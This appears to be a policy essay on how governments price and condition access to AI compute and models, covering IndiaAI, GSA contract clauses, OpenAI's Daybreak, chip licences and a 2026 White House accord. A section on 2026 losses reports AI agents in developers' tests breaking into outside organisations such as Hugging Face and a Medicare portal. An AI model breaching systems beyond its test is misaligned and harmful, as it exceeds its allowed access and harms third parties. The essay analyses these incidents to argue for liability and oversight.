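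Before India grants compute time, applicants must log in through a government identity service and officials verify their documents. IndiaAI also asks for a project proposal and says it carries out regular audits. But it approves small requests automatically, without committee review.

### Government purchases of model access

According to GSA's announcement, the new ChatGPT agreement incorporates the agency's AI terms "to help safeguard government data". This protects the government as the buyer, but a citizen harmed when an agency relies on a wrong answer is not a party to the contract.

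GSA first drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in early 2026, under the title *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). Agencies could have put AI systems to riskier uses at no extra charge. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that suppliers would have to remove safeguards and that responsible companies might stop selling to the government.

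GSA dropped both provisions in June. Its revised clause limits the licence to the purposes in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that an agency would have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

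Suppliers' own rules probably protect outsiders more. OpenAI's enterprise agreement for GSA customers makes the company's policies part of the contract. But the government has punished one supplier for insisting on limits on use. ExecutiveGov reports that GSA terminated Anthropic's first OneGov agreement during its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. GSA was offering Claude again by October, but the episode gives other suppliers a reason to ask for fewer limits.

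The general law also does little to make an agency pay for the harm it causes. A person harmed by an official's carelessness can often sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, although the act excludes many policy judgements. The award usually comes from the Treasury's Judgment Fund rather than the agency's budget. An agency that compares Claude's token price with the staff time it would save therefore has no financial reason to count the risk to the public.

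OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, comes closest to charging for risk. From October 2026, every verified government body gets Daybreak Blue, a version for defenders, at half the commercial price, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Government bodies can also request Daybreak Red, a more dangerous version that can test whether a software flaw is exploitable, but they pay full price for it. The price depends on the tool rather than the user, so a careless agency pays the same for Red as a careful one.

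### Restricted models and chips

Executive Order 14409 sets neither a price nor a liability rule for trusted partners. It does direct the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Unlike a uniform fee, prosecution burdens attackers alone, but it deters only those who expect to be caught.

The framework containing the conditions for partners is unpublished, but the government's conditions for one developer, Anthropic, are known. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 30 allowed the Commerce Department to reimpose controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Changed circumstances could include almost anything, so partners could lose Mythos 5 because of something Anthropic or another user had done.

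Chip licences rely even more on conditions. The US government worries most that chip sales will strengthen the Chinese army. No court could make a Chinese cloud company pay for that harm, so BIS has to prevent it by refusing the sale.

### Losses to outsiders in 2026

Several of the year's best-known harms to outsiders happened during developers' own tests and internal use, when nobody was buying access. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

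There appears to be no public figure for what any of these incidents cost the victims, and no announcement that a developer compensated them. A breached organisation usually pays for its own investigation and repairs at first, so taxpayers pay when a public portal is breached, unless the developer reimburses them. The incidents also interrupted the developers' work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks.

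Customers' prices didn't rise to reflect the incidents. OpenAI announced its 50% government discount on September 10, less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic charged a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 in November than it had for Fable 5.1 in September. Competition and cheaper computing could easily explain both cuts. Controls on the most capable cyber tools did become more elaborate, with separate tiers and verification, although both companies had begun restricting such tools before July.

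Higher customer prices wouldn't have prevented these breaches. Suppose a test run costs a developer $5,000 in computing and has a 1-in-500 chance of a breach that costs an outsider $2 million. The expected harm is $4,000, so the run costs society $9,000. Better isolation that costs $1,000 a run and halves the risk would save outsiders $2,000 on average. The developer has a financial reason to buy it only if it expects to bear at least half of the outsiders' loss, through compensation, lost business or delay. A tax on tokens sold to customers wouldn't change that calculation, but liability would.

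### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 covers developers' internal use. Each company promised controls to ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each also promised an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

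Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. He described the developers as companies "whose costs are borne by the American people".

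CNA reports that by December 31, 2026, the deadline for the team and auditor, each company is also to announce a process for controls that monitor its models' behaviour. By January 31, 2027, when the minimum standards are due, each company "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

The accord does not set a price on harm. Its published commitments include no fee, fine or fund for victims, so a company that misses a date owes no money. Compliance will cost very little per customer. If the team and auditor cost a developer $20 million a year and it sells $20 billion of access, the accord costs it 0.1% of sales, whether the customer is a hospital or an attacker. The controls could still prevent more harm than a price would, because they apply to the test before it goes wrong. The announcement due on December 31 is the easiest promise for outsiders to check. They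 will be able to judge the audits only if companies publish the results.

### The case against under-pricing

Defenders of current terms can point out that most subsidised users run small research jobs, and the published limits support this. India's automatic approval stops at 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days. In Britain, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months through its Gateway route, enough to run fewer than five chips continuously. A notice reposted by Startup Networks offers larger grants of between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours for six-month projects, but even the maximum is less than half a per cent of the GPU-hours Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B.

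Grants too small to train a new frontier model could still be used to do harm, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computing than training it. Limits on a project's computing time also don't show what the project does with that time. Isambard-AI reduces the risk by tying each project to an approved research grant, unless the university agrees otherwise.

The subsidy is much larger than any plausible ordinary harm from such projects. A free H100-hour is worth $3.10 at the market index, while the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss in the earlier example adds only 10 cents of expected harm per hour. If the free hour is under-priced, the main reason is that the research benefits others by less than $3.10. Leaving expected harm out of the price makes little difference unless the project could contribute to a catastrophe.

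Harm can be a larger share of the price when users buy tokens for a powerful model. In the British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a break-in cost $168 on average. Suppose that one in every million jobs at that price is a successful attack that costs its victim $20 million. The expected harm is then $20 a job, or 12% of the price. Nobody has published the true proportion of attacks, but if it were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $200 a job, more than the price.

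How early access helps defenders is better documented, though mostly by the sellers. Anthropic says a state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. According to Fortune (2026), the first organisations with access to Mythos included large technology companies and banks, so their repairs may protect millions of customers. Nobody has yet published how many of the flaws they found have been repaired.

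OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of support for front-line cyber defenders, including subsidised access, training and technical help. The formula can justify such discounts. If Daybreak Blue's full price just covers its cost, the 50% discount is right when each dollar of use, measured at full price, brings outsiders 50 cents more benefit than harm. The net benefit could well be higher for a small utility that repairs its control system, but it would be lower for an agency that buys Blue and never acts on its findings.

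Screening can also reduce harm, as a price would, and it works better than a price when a few users cause most of the harm. In the earlier example, one user in 1,000 causes $1,000 of harm an hour, an average of $1 across all users. Suppose a check costs $100 for a 1,000-hour project, catches 90% of dangerous users and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones, whose work is worth $2 an hour more than it costs. The check prevents about 90 cents of harm an hour. It costs 10 cents an hour and loses about 2 cents of useful work, a total of about 12 cents, so it is worthwhile. If it caught only 10% of dangerous users, it would prevent just 10 cents of harm an hour for the same total cost.

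The argument for screening therefore depends on how well the checks work, and there is little evidence on that. Isambard-AI relies on what institutions declare about themselves, and ACCESS relies on project leaders, who may badly want more help. For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI verifies that a body is part of the government, but this doesn't show that the body keeps its passwords safe. These checks may be good enough for ordinary research, but the fact that they exist doesn't show that they catch dangerous users.

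### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be outsiders' losses per million tokens or GPU-hours, counted separately for researchers, government agencies, verified defenders, ordinary customers and developers' own tests. The discount for verified defenders would be easier to justify if they caused much less harm per token than other customers. If most losses came from developers' tests, as in the best-known cases of 2026, governments would do better to focus on liability and developers' internal controls than on access prices.

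Some of the data must already exist, because ACCESS users have to report security breaches and Anthropic agreed in June to report malicious activity to the government. But neither arrangement lets the public see how much a loss cost or what kind of user caused it. A common form could record the victim's loss, who paid, the type of access, and whether the attacker could have done the same with another model. Regulators could withhold victims' names and technical details.

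Even a record with no losses would help in estimating moderate risks. NSF had counted more than 800 NAIRR projects by September 2026. If a careful review found that none of them had caused a $1 million loss, the chance of such a loss would probably be below about 0.4% per project, using the standard 95% limit for an event that hasn't yet occurred. For a 10,000-hour project, expected harm from such losses would then be below about 38 cents an hour. The same record would be almost no help in estimating the risk of a $1 billion loss, since a 0.4% chance would still mean up to $375 of expected harm an hour.

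Audits of access conditions would show whether screening works well enough to justify how much governments rely on it. An auditor could pick projects at random and compare what each one ran with what it declared. Officials could also publish how many applicants they rejected on security grounds and how many accounts they later closed. For model access, testers could pose as unsuitable applicants and count how often a developer approved them. Those results would supply the detection rate needed to judge whether the check in the example is worth its cost.
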